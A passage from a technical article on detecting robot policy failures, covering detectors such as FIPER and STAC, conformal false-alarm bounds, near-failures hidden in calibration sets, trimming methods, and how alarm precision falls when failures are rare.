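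Those failures were visible on video, though. A vision-language model given video of the rollouts detected 85% of them and raised no alarm on 93% of successes, the same share as STAC. The distance $d$ therefore depends on what the monitor measures. Using a new source of information can raise the limit, whereas changing the threshold only trades missed failures against false alarms. However, Agia and colleagues had to try several models and prompts to get this result, and the formal bound on false alarms covers only STAC.

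### FIPER

Römer and colleagues presented their two-score detector, FIPER, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It needs no failure data.

The unfamiliarity score uses two neural networks that read the policy's internal summary of the camera images. The first has fixed random weights. Römer and colleagues train the second to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful rollouts. The score is the size of the difference between the two outputs, which nearly match on observations similar to those and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones.

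The other score measures how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. FIPER samples a batch of action sequences, divides the space around the gripper into cells, and counts how many samples fall into each cell at each future step. It then computes the entropy of these counts, which is low if the samples gather in a few cells and high if they scatter. Entropy suits this purpose better than variance because an arm that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right produces two tight clusters far apart, which have high variance but low entropy, and both options are good.

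FIPER sums each of its two scores over a sliding window of recent steps and raises an alarm if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same step. Proposition 1, the main theoretical result, states that a new successful rollout under familiar conditions triggers an alarm with probability at most $\delta$ (called $\alpha$ in earlier sections). Römer and colleagues write that it "quantifies the ability of FIPER to recognize successes as such, not failures". They add that a result about failures would require failure data, which they chose not to use.

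They tested FIPER on 1,500 rollouts in three simulated tasks and 40 in two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They calibrated it on 50 successes per simulated task and ten per real task. They also tried a version that raises an alarm if either score is high, and three types of threshold. The results below are averages over the five tasks and ten target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

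| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Covered by Proposition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Constant | 59% | 87% | Yes |
| Both scores | Band over the whole rollout | 72% | 84% | Yes |
| Both scores | Separate for each time step | 91% | 65% | No |
| Either score | Constant | 93% | 43% | No |
| Either score | Band over the whole rollout | 98% | 18% | No |
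| Either score | Separate for each time step | 100% | 5% | No |

The paper's main results come from the version in the third row, which caught 91% of failures. The two versions with a proven bound on the probability of an alarm in a successful rollout caught 59% and 72%. The third-row version also raises alarms earlier, after 30% of the maximum rollout length on average, compared with 45% and 47%. But it calibrates each time step separately, so it has no such bound, and about a third of successful rollouts triggered an alarm.

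Even the versions covered by the proposition flagged 13% and 16% of successes, compared with an average target of 5.5%. Römer and colleagues explain that many test rollouts took place under altered conditions, to which the proposition does not apply. They also trained the unfamiliarity network on the calibration rollouts, although they note that the proposition strictly requires separate sets.

Requiring both scores preserves the bound for a simple reason. Every rollout flagged under this rule has a high action score, so it would also trigger an alarm from the action score alone. If $F_O$ and $F_A$ are the events that the observation score and the action score cross their thresholds at some point, then

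$$P(\text{both high at the same step}) \le P(F_A) \le \delta.$$

This holds whether or not the two scores are independent. But the first inequality also holds for failed rollouts. Any failure that triggers an alarm when both scores are required would also trigger one from either score alone, while failures that only one score catches will be missed. With fixed thresholds, requiring both scores can therefore only add misses.

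The extra condition may add few missed failures. On its own, and with a somewhat different window, the action score caught 92% of failures and raised no alarm on 56% of successes. FIPER's main version, which includes the extra condition, also caught about 92% of failures and raised no alarm on 65% of successes. In these tests the condition removed false alarms and almost no correct ones, but the proof would be equally valid if it had removed most of the correct alarms.

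A builder can recover some of the lost sensitivity by calibrating the combined rule directly. At each step, the detector divides each score by its threshold and keeps the smaller result. The highest of these values in a rollout is the rollout's score. Successes rarely have two high scores at once, so the new threshold is typically lower. The false-alarm bound still holds if the builder fixed the original thresholds on other data.

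Römer and colleagues recommend the rule that needs only one high score when failures could endanger people or damage expensive equipment, and suggest a constant threshold for it. In their tests this rule cut the miss rate from 41% to 7%, but it also flagged 57% of successful rollouts.

### Unusual rollouts and failed rollouts

A detector that learns what normal rollouts look like can notice anomalies, which are departures from the recorded normal behaviour. A failure is an attempt that does not achieve the task, and it need not be an anomaly, so the detector may miss it.

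*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) gives examples of harmless anomalies, such as a fly landing on the table or a person walking past in the background. In its soldering task, stray screws in the work area were an anomaly, but dropping the soldering iron was a failure. Conversely, the misplaced covers in the experiments of Agia and colleagues were failures, but STAC did not detect them as anomalies.

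The FIPER tests show roughly how often a policy fails under its training conditions or succeeds under altered ones. In three simulated tasks, Römer and colleagues ran some rollouts under the training conditions and others with changed block sizes, target positions or shapes. Their success rates imply that about 180 of roughly 800 failures happened under the training conditions. About 430 rollouts succeeded under the altered ones. In the block-sorting task, the policy still succeeded in 57% of altered rollouts, compared with 89% of ordinary ones.

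A failure under ordinary conditions can still become unusual, for example when a block falls off the table. Both FIPER scores were on average higher in these failures than in successes under altered conditions, so the objection is partly right. But a detector that only measures similarity to earlier images can fail to distinguish failures from successes. Agia and colleagues tested three detectors of this type on boxes of unfamiliar sizes, where the policy succeeded 41% of the time. The detectors caught every failure but also raised an alarm in every successful rollout.

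Rolland and colleagues add a second step to address the problem. When their detector finds an anomaly, a vision-language model compares the current image with one from a successful demonstration and assesses whether the difference matters. This removes many false alarms, but in the soldering example it also introduced a few missed failures. Like the requirement for two high scores, such a filter can only cancel alarms.

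*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) studies when an algorithm can learn to recognise data of a kind that was absent from its training set. It proves that a guarantee for this task always needs extra conditions on the data, so it cannot be distribution-free. Conformal prediction is distribution-free for successes, but this property does not carry over to failures.

### High detection rates in tests

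Published detectors often catch most of the failures in their tests. FIPER, for example, caught 91%. These results are evidence, but only about the failures that the researchers happened to produce.

In the comparison by Römer and colleagues, STAC caught 9% of failures in sorting blocks, 35% in stacking blocks, 49% in pushing a T-shaped object, 69% in folding the pretzel and 100% in pushing the chair. FIPER's rates varied much less, from 75% to 100%. All ten failed pretzel rollouts came from changes the researchers made, such as moving the rope or twisting it around its own axis. Detection rates might be different for failures with other causes, such as a frayed rope or a slipping gripper.

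The detection rate depends on the mix of failures as well as the detector. If half of a robot's failures resembled the erratic box failures, of which STAC caught 99%, and half resembled the misplaced covers, of which it caught 12%, STAC would catch about 56% overall. If nine in ten resembled the misplaced covers and the rest resembled the box failures, it would catch about 21%. The successful rollouts and the threshold could be the same in both cases.

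Test results can also overstate a detector's performance when researchers use them to choose its settings. Römer and colleagues chose the window size and threshold type that gave each method its best score across all test tasks. This is a fair way to compare methods, but each method will probably do somewhat worse on new tasks.

### Failures that show late or not at all

For many tasks, every failure shows eventually, if only because the task never gets done, but the evidence may come too late to be useful. Römer and colleagues compared scores that add up over the whole rollout with scores over a short window, and concluded that the cumulative scores recognise failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer. A timer set to the usual rollout duration would catch many of the same failures, but only after that time had passed.

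Agia and colleagues saw an extreme case when they gave vision-language models a single image of the box task instead of a video. The models could not tell whether the lids were closed. GPT-4o declared every rollout a failure once the time limit had passed, so it detected every failure but also raised a false alarm on every success.

Other failures never appear in the data the monitor records. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied this in software. AI agents wrote programs that then ran on their own in five settings, including arcade games, a simulated web service and a set of office apps. The researchers changed the environment so that some programs failed, then tested a general monitor that had learned the normal ranges of recorded quantities from 20 ordinary runs.

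In two games and the web service, the monitor missed between 0% and 18% of failures. In the office apps, where the program had to compile a daily report, it missed 61%. The program could not observe whether its report was correct, and the changes affected details such as data formats, which the monitor did not record. Cao and colleagues also confirmed that unusual runs can still succeed. In the games and the web service, the monitor raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of the cases in which the environment had changed but the program still worked.

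Robots have similar blind spots. An arm that tightens a screw with too little force may produce the same images and joint movements as one that tightens it properly. For a monitor that reads only these signals, $d$ is close to zero for this failure, however long it runs. A torque sensor would make the failure visible. Similarly, when Cao and colleagues added 32 recorded relations to the programs' own checks, most of the misses disappeared, even with relations chosen at random.

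### Assumptions that would give a bound

A bound on misses needs some information about failures, and there are several ways to supply it.

A builder could get a bound on missed failures by assuming a shape for the failure scores. Suppose that success scores follow a bell curve and failure scores follow the same curve, shifted upward. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector catches 26% of failures if the shift is one standard deviation, 64% if it is two and 91% if it is three. Successful rollouts can confirm the bell curve for success scores but not the size of the shift, so the bound depends on a guess about the shift.

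Some failures have known physical effects, so a builder can detect them without guessing how they will appear in the data. If a dropped nut always makes the measured grip force fall to zero, an alarm triggered by that fall catches every dropped nut as long as the sensor works. Such alarms cover only the failure types the builder thought of.

A reliable check of whether the task is complete gives a broader guarantee. If a robot has 60 seconds to complete a task and a sensor can verify completion, an alarm that sounds at 60 seconds if the task is incomplete catches every failure, though possibly after it has done damage. In the software experiments, a rule of this kind raised an alarm when the number of successful events fell below half its usual value. It missed 7% to 9% of failures in three of the four settings where the monitor could observe such events. In the fourth, a survival game, it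 missed two of only eight failures (25%).

It can also be enough to know how many rollouts fail, without knowing which. Suppose a factory lets the robot finish every rollout, even after an alarm, and counts the faulty products at the end of the month. If $a$ is the share of all rollouts with an alarm and $b$ is the share that fail, then

$$\text{detection rate} \ge \frac{a - (1-b)\,\alpha}{b}.$$

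If 2,000 of 10,000 rollouts fail and the detector raises 1,800 alarms, a 5% bound on the false-alarm rate allows about 400 false alarms among the 8,000 successes. At least 1,400 alarms are then correct, so the detector catches at least 70% of the failures. This calculation is valid only if the false-alarm bound holds for the threshold in use and conditions have not changed since calibration.

The most direct way to bound missed failures is to record failures and label them. The rank argument then works for failures as it does for successes, without any assumption about the shape of their scores. The builder still has to assume that future failures will be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

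## When the successful runs hide near-failures

Conformal calibration compares a new observation with reference data that is, in the words of Hennhöfer and colleagues, "known to be normal". But a success label describes only how a rollout ended. Suppose the arm drops the nut, grips it again by luck on the second try and lowers it onto the peg just before time runs out. The rollout enters the calibration set as a success, along with the high score from the moment of the drop. It is a near-failure, meaning a rollout that succeeded despite a serious error, or only through a lucky recovery or a narrow escape. A few near-failures can raise the threshold so far that the detector misses failures it would otherwise catch.

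### How near-failures get into the calibration set

In many near-failures, the robot goes off course and then recovers. *FailureSpot* examines simulated rollouts frame by frame and, for successful ones with such a recovery, marks when the robot clearly deviated from the task and when it returned to normal execution. These rollouts are still labeled "success".

Harmless collisions are another source of hidden near-failures. An arm that knocks against a shelf and still delivers its object passes any check of the final position alone. In *RLMM-Flow* (2026), a framework for robots that drive and grasp, a run counts as a success only if the gripper ends within 4 cm and 20° of its target and the whole trajectory is free of collisions.

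Sometimes a run labeled successful actually failed. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot whose own success check used only its joint readings. Bedi varied the position and friction of the objects to provoke errors and collected 500 rollouts per task that the robot had marked as successes. The robot had actually failed in 238 of the 500 (48%) when passing a cube from one arm to the other, and in 159 (32%) when inserting a peg. These shares are high because Bedi provoked the errors, but a simple automatic check could make the same mistakes in normal use.

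Some successes are also borderline, such as the slow and jittery ones that Xu and colleagues thought might deserve a failure label. When an operator stops a wobbling robot early, the calibration set is missing some runs that would have recovered, which distorts it in a different way.

### What five near-failures do to the threshold

With 99 successes and a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. Suppose five of the 99 are near-failures and have the five highest scores. The threshold is then the lowest near-failure score, so a new clean success can trigger an alarm only if it outscores all 94 clean calibration runs. The probability of that is at most 1/95, or about 1%.

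If the builder had left out the five near-failures, the threshold would have been the 91st smallest of the 94 clean scores, and the false-alarm probability would have been 4/95, or about 4%. Including the near-failures therefore reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses every failure that scores between the 91st clean score and the lowest near-failure. This gap can be wide if the near-failures were severe. With only 19 successes, as in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, one near-failure is enough to set the threshold.

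A formula for large calibration sets shows how the effect grows. Let $\eta$ be the hidden share, meaning the share of near-failures among the labeled successes, and let $D$ be the share of these near-failures that score above the threshold. Calibration fixes the alarm rate over all labeled successes at about $\alpha$. If $f$ is the alarm rate for clean successes, then

$$\alpha \approx (1-\eta)\,f + \eta D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f \approx \frac{\alpha - \eta D}{1-\eta}.$$

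If every near-failure scores above the threshold, $D = 1$ and the rate for clean successes falls to $(\alpha-\eta)/(1-\eta)$. The table gives illustrative numbers for the effect on detection at a 5% target, assuming success scores follow a bell curve and failure scores follow the same curve shifted upward by two standard deviations.

| Hidden share of near-failures | Clean successes flagged | Failures caught |
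|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 64% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 60% |
| 2% | 3.1% | 55% |
| 3% | 2.1% | 48% |
| 4% | 1.0% | 38% |

When the share $\eta$ of near-failures among the successful runs exceeds $\alpha$, the threshold falls among the near-failures' scores. If real failures score like the near-failures, and both score above all clean successes, the detector catches only a fraction $\alpha/\eta$ of the failures, even though the score separates failures from clean successes perfectly. At $\alpha = 5\%$, it catches half of the failures when $\eta$ is 10%, and about 16% when $\eta$ is 32%, the share in Bedi's peg task.

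### What the bound then covers

The false-alarm guarantee still holds when some of the successful runs are near-failures. If the same process labels the calibration runs and the future runs, a new labeled success is exchangeable with the old ones, and the detector flags it with probability at most 5%. But the guarantee covers the mixture of clean successes and near-failures, so an alarm during a near-failure counts toward the 5% as a false alarm, even if the operator would have wanted it.

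Testing the detector on new successes does not reveal the problem, because the alarm rate on a fresh batch with the same kind of labels will be about 5%, as expected.

Failures mislabeled as successes also distort the miss rate. In the first section's table of 100 rollouts, the detector missed 6 of 20 failures, or 30%. If 5 of the 76 silent successes were really failures, it missed 11 of 25, or 44%.

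Whether near-failures belong in the calibration set depends on what the alarm is for. If a robot sorts soft toys and reliably picks up whatever it drops, stopping it after every drop would waste time, so the threshold should tolerate drops. If the same robot handles glass, the operator wants to know about every drop, so rollouts that recovered from one should not count as normal.

### When hidden failures raise the false-alarm rate

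By the same formula, contamination has the opposite effect when $D$ is smaller than $\alpha$. The hidden rollouts then exceed the threshold less often than clean ones do, and the false-alarm rate on clean successes rises above $\alpha$. This could happen with STAC, which gave low scores when the policy steadily placed a cover in the wrong spot. If a grader mistakenly marked such rollouts as successes, their low scores would enter the calibration set and lower the threshold.

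The increase is limited, though. If none of the hidden rollouts exceed the threshold, $f$ is $\alpha/(1-\eta)$, so even a hidden share of 20% raises a 5% rate only to 6.25%. In the example with 99 successes, if the five lowest scores came from hidden failures, the threshold would be the 90th smallest of the 94 clean scores, and the false-alarm probability would be 5/95, or 5.3%.

Simulations in Wang's *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) closely match this limit. The task was to predict a number with a margin of error, at an intended error rate of 10%. Wang replaced 20% of the calibration data with points from elsewhere that the model predicted very accurately, so they had low scores. The error rate on clean data rose to 12.9%, close to the 12.5% that the formula gives.

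The formula assumes that the score was fixed beforehand and that only the calibration set is contaminated. If the builder also trains the score on rollouts with hidden near-failures, such as dropping and retrieving a nut, both near-failures and similar real failures may score lower. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), a study of searches for new particles, therefore limits its proof that contamination is safe to the case where the contaminating events tend to score higher than ordinary ones.

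### The theorem on contaminated reference data

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give an exact version of this argument for finite calibration sets. Suppose the set contains $n_0$ clean points and $n_1$ hidden outliers, and let $\hat F_1(\hat q)$ be the share of those outliers that score at or below the threshold $\hat q$. They prove that

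$$P(\text{false alarm on a clean point}) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\Big(1-\alpha-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat F_1(\hat q)\big]\Big).$$

In the example with 99 successes, $n_0$ is 94, $n_1$ is 5, and one of the five near-failures lies exactly at the threshold, so $\hat F_1(\hat q)$ is 0.2. The right-hand side is 1/95, which matches the direct count. The false-alarm rate stays below $\alpha$ as long as outliers exceed the threshold with probability greater than $\alpha$. Bashari and colleagues argue that this is usually true, because a reasonably accurate detector gives outliers high scores.

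They tested the theory on nine datasets. Six used photographs from a standard collection as normal data and images from other collections as outliers, with 3,000 calibration images and a 2% target. The table gives averages over these six. The last column compares detection rates with those of the uncleaned set when 5% of the images were outliers.

| Calibration set | False alarms, 1% outliers | False alarms, 3% outliers | False alarms, 5% outliers | Relative detection rate, 5% outliers |
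|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.00 |
| All outliers removed (ideal) | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.67 |
| Highest scores removed without checking | 2.6% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 2.45 |
| 50 highest scores checked, outliers removed | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.38 |
| 50 random images checked, only clean ones kept | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.41 |

Leaving the sets uncleaned reduced detection considerably. In one of the six datasets, with 5% outliers, the detector caught 22% of the test outliers, compared with about 36% after ideal cleaning. With $\alpha = 2\%$, $\eta = 5\%$ and $D = 22\%$, the large-sample formula gives a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, which matches the measured rate.

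### Trimming the suspicious successes

Deleting the highest-scoring successes to remove near-failures, then recalibrating, can cause too many false alarms. When Bashari and colleagues deleted exactly as many points as there were outliers, the false-alarm rate still rose to more than twice the target (third row of the table). Some clean points also have high scores, and deleting them makes normal scores look lower than they are.

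Deleting high-scoring successes before calibration can push the false-alarm rate above its nominal bound. Suppose none of the 99 successful runs is a near-failure, but a cautious builder deletes the five with the highest scores. The new threshold is the 91st smallest of the remaining 94 scores, which was also the 91st smallest of the original 99. A new success exceeds it with probability 9%, although the detector's nominal bound is 5%.

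Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, a method that avoids most of this. A person examines only the $m$ points with the highest scores and deletes the true outliers, keeping every clean point however high its score. If $m$ is at most $\alpha(n+1)$, and the outliers left in the set still tend to score high, the false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha + 1/(n_0+1)$. In the table, Label-Trim with 50 checks among 3,000 images kept false alarms at or below the target. It recovered nearly all of the lost detection when 1% of the images were outliers. With 5%, the set contained 150 outliers, so 50 checks could remove at most a third of them.

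For 99 successes and a 5% target, the condition allows the builder to check five rollouts. The builder watches the five with the highest scores and deletes any with drops or collisions. If there are five near-failures and they have the highest scores, this removes them all. With 94 clean rollouts, the theorem's bound is about 6.1%.

Robot calibration sets are often small enough to check completely. Watching all 99 rollouts takes less than an hour at half a minute each. If the reviewer judges every rollout by the same standard without seeing the scores, the remaining successes are an ordinary clean set for that standard, and the original 5% bound applies. Label-Trim is more useful for sets with thousands of rollouts from simulation or a large fleet. Checking only a small random sample leaves too few rollouts, and in the table it gave a detection rate less than half that of the uncleaned set.

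A builder could also filter the successes with an automatic rule, such as removing rollouts that took unusually long. Wang analyses filters of this kind, which use a quantity other than the detector's score, and shows that they change the calibration distribution even when nothing is contaminated. If $K$ is 1 for rollouts that the filter keeps and 0 for the others, then among clean rollouts

$$P(S \le t \mid K=1) - P(S \le t) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbf{1}\{S \le t\},\, K\big)}{P(K=1)}.$$

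The right-hand side is zero if the filter's decisions are unrelated to the score. If the filter tends to keep low-scoring clean rollouts, the right-hand side is positive, the threshold is too low, and false alarms increase. Filtering by duration carries this risk because slow successes may well have higher scores than fast ones.

A filter also has to recognise the contaminated data. In Wang's simulation, the contaminating points had very unusual inputs, and a filter that detected them reduced the error rate from 12.9% to 10.5%, close to the 10.2% of a clean set. When the filter kept clean and contaminated points equally often, the error rate was still 12.5%. In a test on US census data, with California as the clean population and other states as contamination, three common filters changed the error rate by at most 0.05 percentage points because they could hardly distinguish the states.

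Wang points out that contaminated data alone can't show whether trimming worked. To check, the builder can record new successes, have a person confirm that they are clean, and run the detector on them with its final threshold. If 59 independent clean rollouts pass without an alarm, the builder can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate on clean successes is at most 5%, however well or badly the trimming worked.

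### FailureSpot and labels for each time step

Detectors such as those in *SAFE* train on whole-rollout labels, so the normal start of a failed rollout also counts as failure. *FailureSpot* instead labels each step. It counts every step from the first clear deviation onward as failure if the rollout fails, but only the steps between the deviation and the recovery if the rollout recovers.

Such labels take a lot of work, so *FailureSpot* limits how many it needs for training:

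1. An automatic rule gives every step a provisional failure score, based on how much consecutive action plans disagree and how large the actions are. A small network pretrains on these scores.
2. The method ranks the unlabeled rollouts by how uncertain the network is about them, averaged over all steps.
3. People label the most uncertain rollouts step by step, and the network trains further on those labels.

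The researchers tested this on three VLAs, with 500 simulated rollouts each from ten long tasks. They trained the detector on three of the tasks and tested it on the seven it had not seen. The labeling budget was 15% of the rollouts from the three training tasks, or about 22 rollouts per VLA.

For π0 on the unfamiliar tasks, the better of two versions reached an AUROC of 0.905 for individual steps, compared with 0.766 for the best competing method. For π0-FAST, a variant of π0, the advantage was small, 0.858 against 0.839. For OpenVLA, the better version scored 0.665, slightly below the 0.677 of a *SAFE* detector. OpenVLA's single-action plans don't overlap, which makes the provisional scores less informative.

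Both the pretraining and the choice of which rollouts to label mattered. For π0 on the unfamiliar tasks, pretraining alone gave a score of 0.307, which is worse than chance. Adding labels for randomly chosen rollouts raised the score to 0.783, and labeling the most uncertain rollouts instead raised it to 0.905. A network trained on the same number of labels without pretraining reached 0.618.

These labels could also be used to remove recovered rollouts from the calibration set, but *FailureSpot* does not do this. It computes its threshold band from successful rollouts, which by its definitions include recovered ones, and its calibration procedure has no step that removes them. If they remain, a better detector makes the contamination worse, because a network that correctly assigns high scores between deviation and recovery gives recovered rollouts some of the highest peaks in the calibration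 set. These peaks raise the band.

*FailureSpot* gives no count of recovered rollouts, so the size of this effect is unknown. The researchers could measure it without extra labeling, because they had already inspected every rollout for the evaluation. A factory that labels only the rollouts in its training budget would still have to check its calibration rollouts. Removing a recovered rollout entirely is safer than cutting out only the failing stretch, because a shortened rollout has fewer steps in which to reach a high score and could make the threshold too low.

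### Grading successes more strictly

Calibration doesn't require step-level labels, because a builder only needs to know whether a serious error occurred at any point in a rollout to decide whether it belongs in the set. *Robometer* (2026), which trains models to judge robot videos, labels outcomes as failure, suboptimal or success in one of its tests. A builder could calibrate only on the full successes and decide separately how to treat the suboptimal rollouts.

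An automatic grader can reduce the work. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) used GPT-5.5, a commercial vision-language model, to screen rollouts for training a small network that corrects the actions of a frozen VLA. GPT-5.5 received the task instruction and the camera images in order, and a successful rollout counted as reliable only if GPT-5.5 found no visible deviation. It also located the start of each failure. In 200 failed simulated rollouts, its estimate was within one action chunk of a human's in 80% of cases and within two in 95%. These figures are encouraging, but they measure how well GPT-5.5 locates the start of known failures, which is easier than noticing a brief fumble in a success.

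How well a grader finds false successes also depends on its sensor. When Bedi trained classifiers to find them, one that used only joint velocities found 97% in the cube task but 65% in the peg task. A classifier that used the final camera image found 99% and 94%. Bedi considers the joint-based results optimistic because they depended on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which sensor noise on a real robot would hide. A camera can also miss failures, such as a part that the gripper has squeezed too hard.

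Strict grading also shrinks the calibration set. If a builder has 19 successes and removes one, the best possible bound rises from 1/20 (5%) to 1/19 (5.3%). With small sets, the builder should record extra rollouts before grading.

The operator will also see more alarms. Suppose 5% of successful rollouts are near-failures, and the detector now flags all of them along with 5% of the rest. It then raises an alarm in almost 10% of the rollouts that would have succeeded.

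## What an alarm means when failures are rare

An operator who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the robot is really failing. This is the detector's precision, the share of alarms that are real failures. The false-alarm rate is instead the share of successful rollouts that raise an alarm. In the first section's table of 100 rollouts, 14 of the 18 alarms were real, so the precision was 78%. But that robot failed in one attempt out of five, and the same detector would have a lower precision on a robot that fails less often.

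Let $\pi$ be the base rate, meaning the share of all rollouts that fail (here a number, not a policy). Let $r$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Out of $N$ rollouts, $\pi N$ fail and the detector flags $r\pi N$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ succeed and the detector flags $f(1-\pi)N$ of those. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{r}{f}.$$

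The second form shows that an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by $r/f$. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate multiplies them by 18. At a 1% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 99, so after an alarm they are 18 to 99, which is a precision of about 15%. The table shows the same detector at several base rates.

| Base rate | Failures caught per 1,000 rollouts | Failures missed | False alarms | Precision | Failures among rollouts without an alarm |
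|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 522 | 58 | 21 | 96% | 13% |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 2% | 0.01% |

In the lower rows, reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection. At a 1% base rate, catching all ten failures instead of nine raises precision only from 15% to 17%. For half of the alarms to be real at that base rate, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 1/110, or 0.9%, which requires at least 109 calibration successes. At a 0.1% base rate, it has to fall to 1/1,110, which requires at least 1,109. Both requirements assume that detection stays at 90%, although raising the threshold usually lowers it.

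Common test measures do not show this problem. Balanced accuracy is 92.5% in every row of the table, and AUROC does not depend on the base rate either. Plain accuracy, which Agia also reports, does depend on the base rate, but a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate when 1% of runs fail.

Published detectors vary a lot in $r/f$. One monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* caught 99% of failures with a 3% false-alarm rate, which would give a precision of 25% at a 1% base rate. The best monitor on the physical robot had a 13% false-alarm rate. Even if it caught every failure, its precision at that base rate would be 7%.

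### How often deployed robots fail

The 58% in the table comes from *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, which introduces a detector called VLA-TuG. In its tests on LIBERO-X, a harder relative of the LIBERO tasks, 1,258 of 2,180 rollouts failed. Researchers need many failures to test a detector, so they often choose conditions that produce them. For this reason, the camera's view was partly blocked in half of the paper's rollouts on the easier LIBERO-10 tasks.

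Robots fail less often in real use. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robot inserted and soldered cables on a motor production line for about five hours, and two of its 324 operations (0.6%) failed. The detector in the table would have caught about two failures and raised about 16 false alarms, a precision of 10%.

Two failures are too few to estimate the base rate precisely, however. If the operations were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.1% and 1.9%, and the precision between 2% and 26%. A short run without failures is even less informative. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. At that rate, the precision would be 75%.

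In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) put the reliability of warehouse picking robots at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists. On a set of much harder tasks, such as turning a key in a lock, robots from Physical Intelligence succeeded only about 52% of the time. The trade publication IIoT World describes an AGIBOT robot that loads tablets into test stations at a Chinese electronics plant, handling about 3,000 units per shift and succeeding more than 99.9% of the time. If those figures are right, the robot fails at most about three times per shift, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 150 false alarms.

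A failure detector's precision falls as the policy improves. Nomagic told Fortune (2026) that a VLA had roughly halved the rate at which its warehouse robots got stuck and needed human help. If a robot's failure rate halved from 1% to 0.5%, an unchanged detector's precision would fall from 15% to 8%.

The base rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Stow* (2025) reports on a warehouse robot that pushes items into fabric storage pods. Human observers sorted 100,000 of its attempts into four outcomes: success, an unproductive cycle in which the robot keeps hold of the item and can try again later, an item on the floor, and damage. Damage is rarer than unproductive cycles, so a larger share of alarms will be false for an operator who wants alarms only for damage than for one who wants them for every unproductive cycle.

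### Why successes alone give no lower limit on precision

Success-only calibration bounds $f$ but leaves $r$ unknown. If the score is unrelated to the outcome, $r$ equals $f$ and the precision equals the base rate, so an alarm carries no information. With STAC's rates in sorting blocks (14% of successes flagged, 9% of failures), an alarm would lower the probability of failure from a 1% base rate to 0.65%. A detector that flags no failures has a precision of zero and can still satisfy any bound on false alarms, so success-only calibration cannot guarantee a precision above zero.

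Once the robot is in use, the overall alarm rate gives some evidence of how many alarms are real. If 8% of all rollouts trigger an alarm and the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, then at least three of every eight alarms are real. This guarantee is weak when failures are rare. If 1% of rollouts fail, even a detector that catches every failure flags at most 6% of rollouts, so the guaranteed share of real alarms is at most 17%.

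The builder can also measure precision directly by checking what happened after each alarm. This takes much less work than measuring the miss rate. At a 1% failure rate, 1,000 rollouts produce about 59 alarms to check, while measuring the miss rate also requires checking the roughly 941 rollouts without an alarm for failures. To check an alarm, the builder has to let the flagged robot finish or have some other way to tell whether the attempt would have failed.

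### A lower limit from two bounds

A guarantee on precision before deployment needs a guarantee on detection too. Suppose the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ and the detection rate is at least $\beta$. Precision rises with detection and falls with false alarms, so the worst case allowed by both bounds gives

$$\text{precision} \ge \frac{\beta\pi}{\beta\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

VLA-TuG uses this formula with a threshold calibrated on both successes and labeled failures. For one setting, it guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and a detection rate of at least 35%, counting only detections made no later than the start of the failure. At the failure rate in its benchmark, precision is therefore at least about 71%.

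The same two guarantees give very different limits elsewhere:

| Base rate | Guaranteed precision with $\alpha$ = 20%, $\beta$ = 35% |
|---|---|
| 58% | 71% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.17% |

In the worst case these guarantees allow, an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.75. Most of the 71% lower limit on precision comes from the benchmark, where 58% of rollouts fail. In another published setting, the false-alarm limit and the guaranteed detection rate are both 15%, and the lower limit on precision is 58%, the same as the failure rate. A detector that raised alarms at random could meet that guarantee.

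The measured rates on familiar tasks were better than the guaranteed ones. In the 20% setting, VLA-TuG flagged 10% of successes and caught 58% of failures in time. At these rates, if 1% of runs failed, about 5% of alarms would be correct.

The formula also requires a base rate $\pi$ for the robot's deployment setting. The limit rises with $\pi$, so a lower bound on the base rate is enough. VLA-TuG found that the failure share could differ considerably between the calibration rollouts and unfamiliar tasks, and suggests updating the estimate with a moving average during deployment. When failures are rare, this average takes many rollouts to settle.

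### Long tasks and repeated checks

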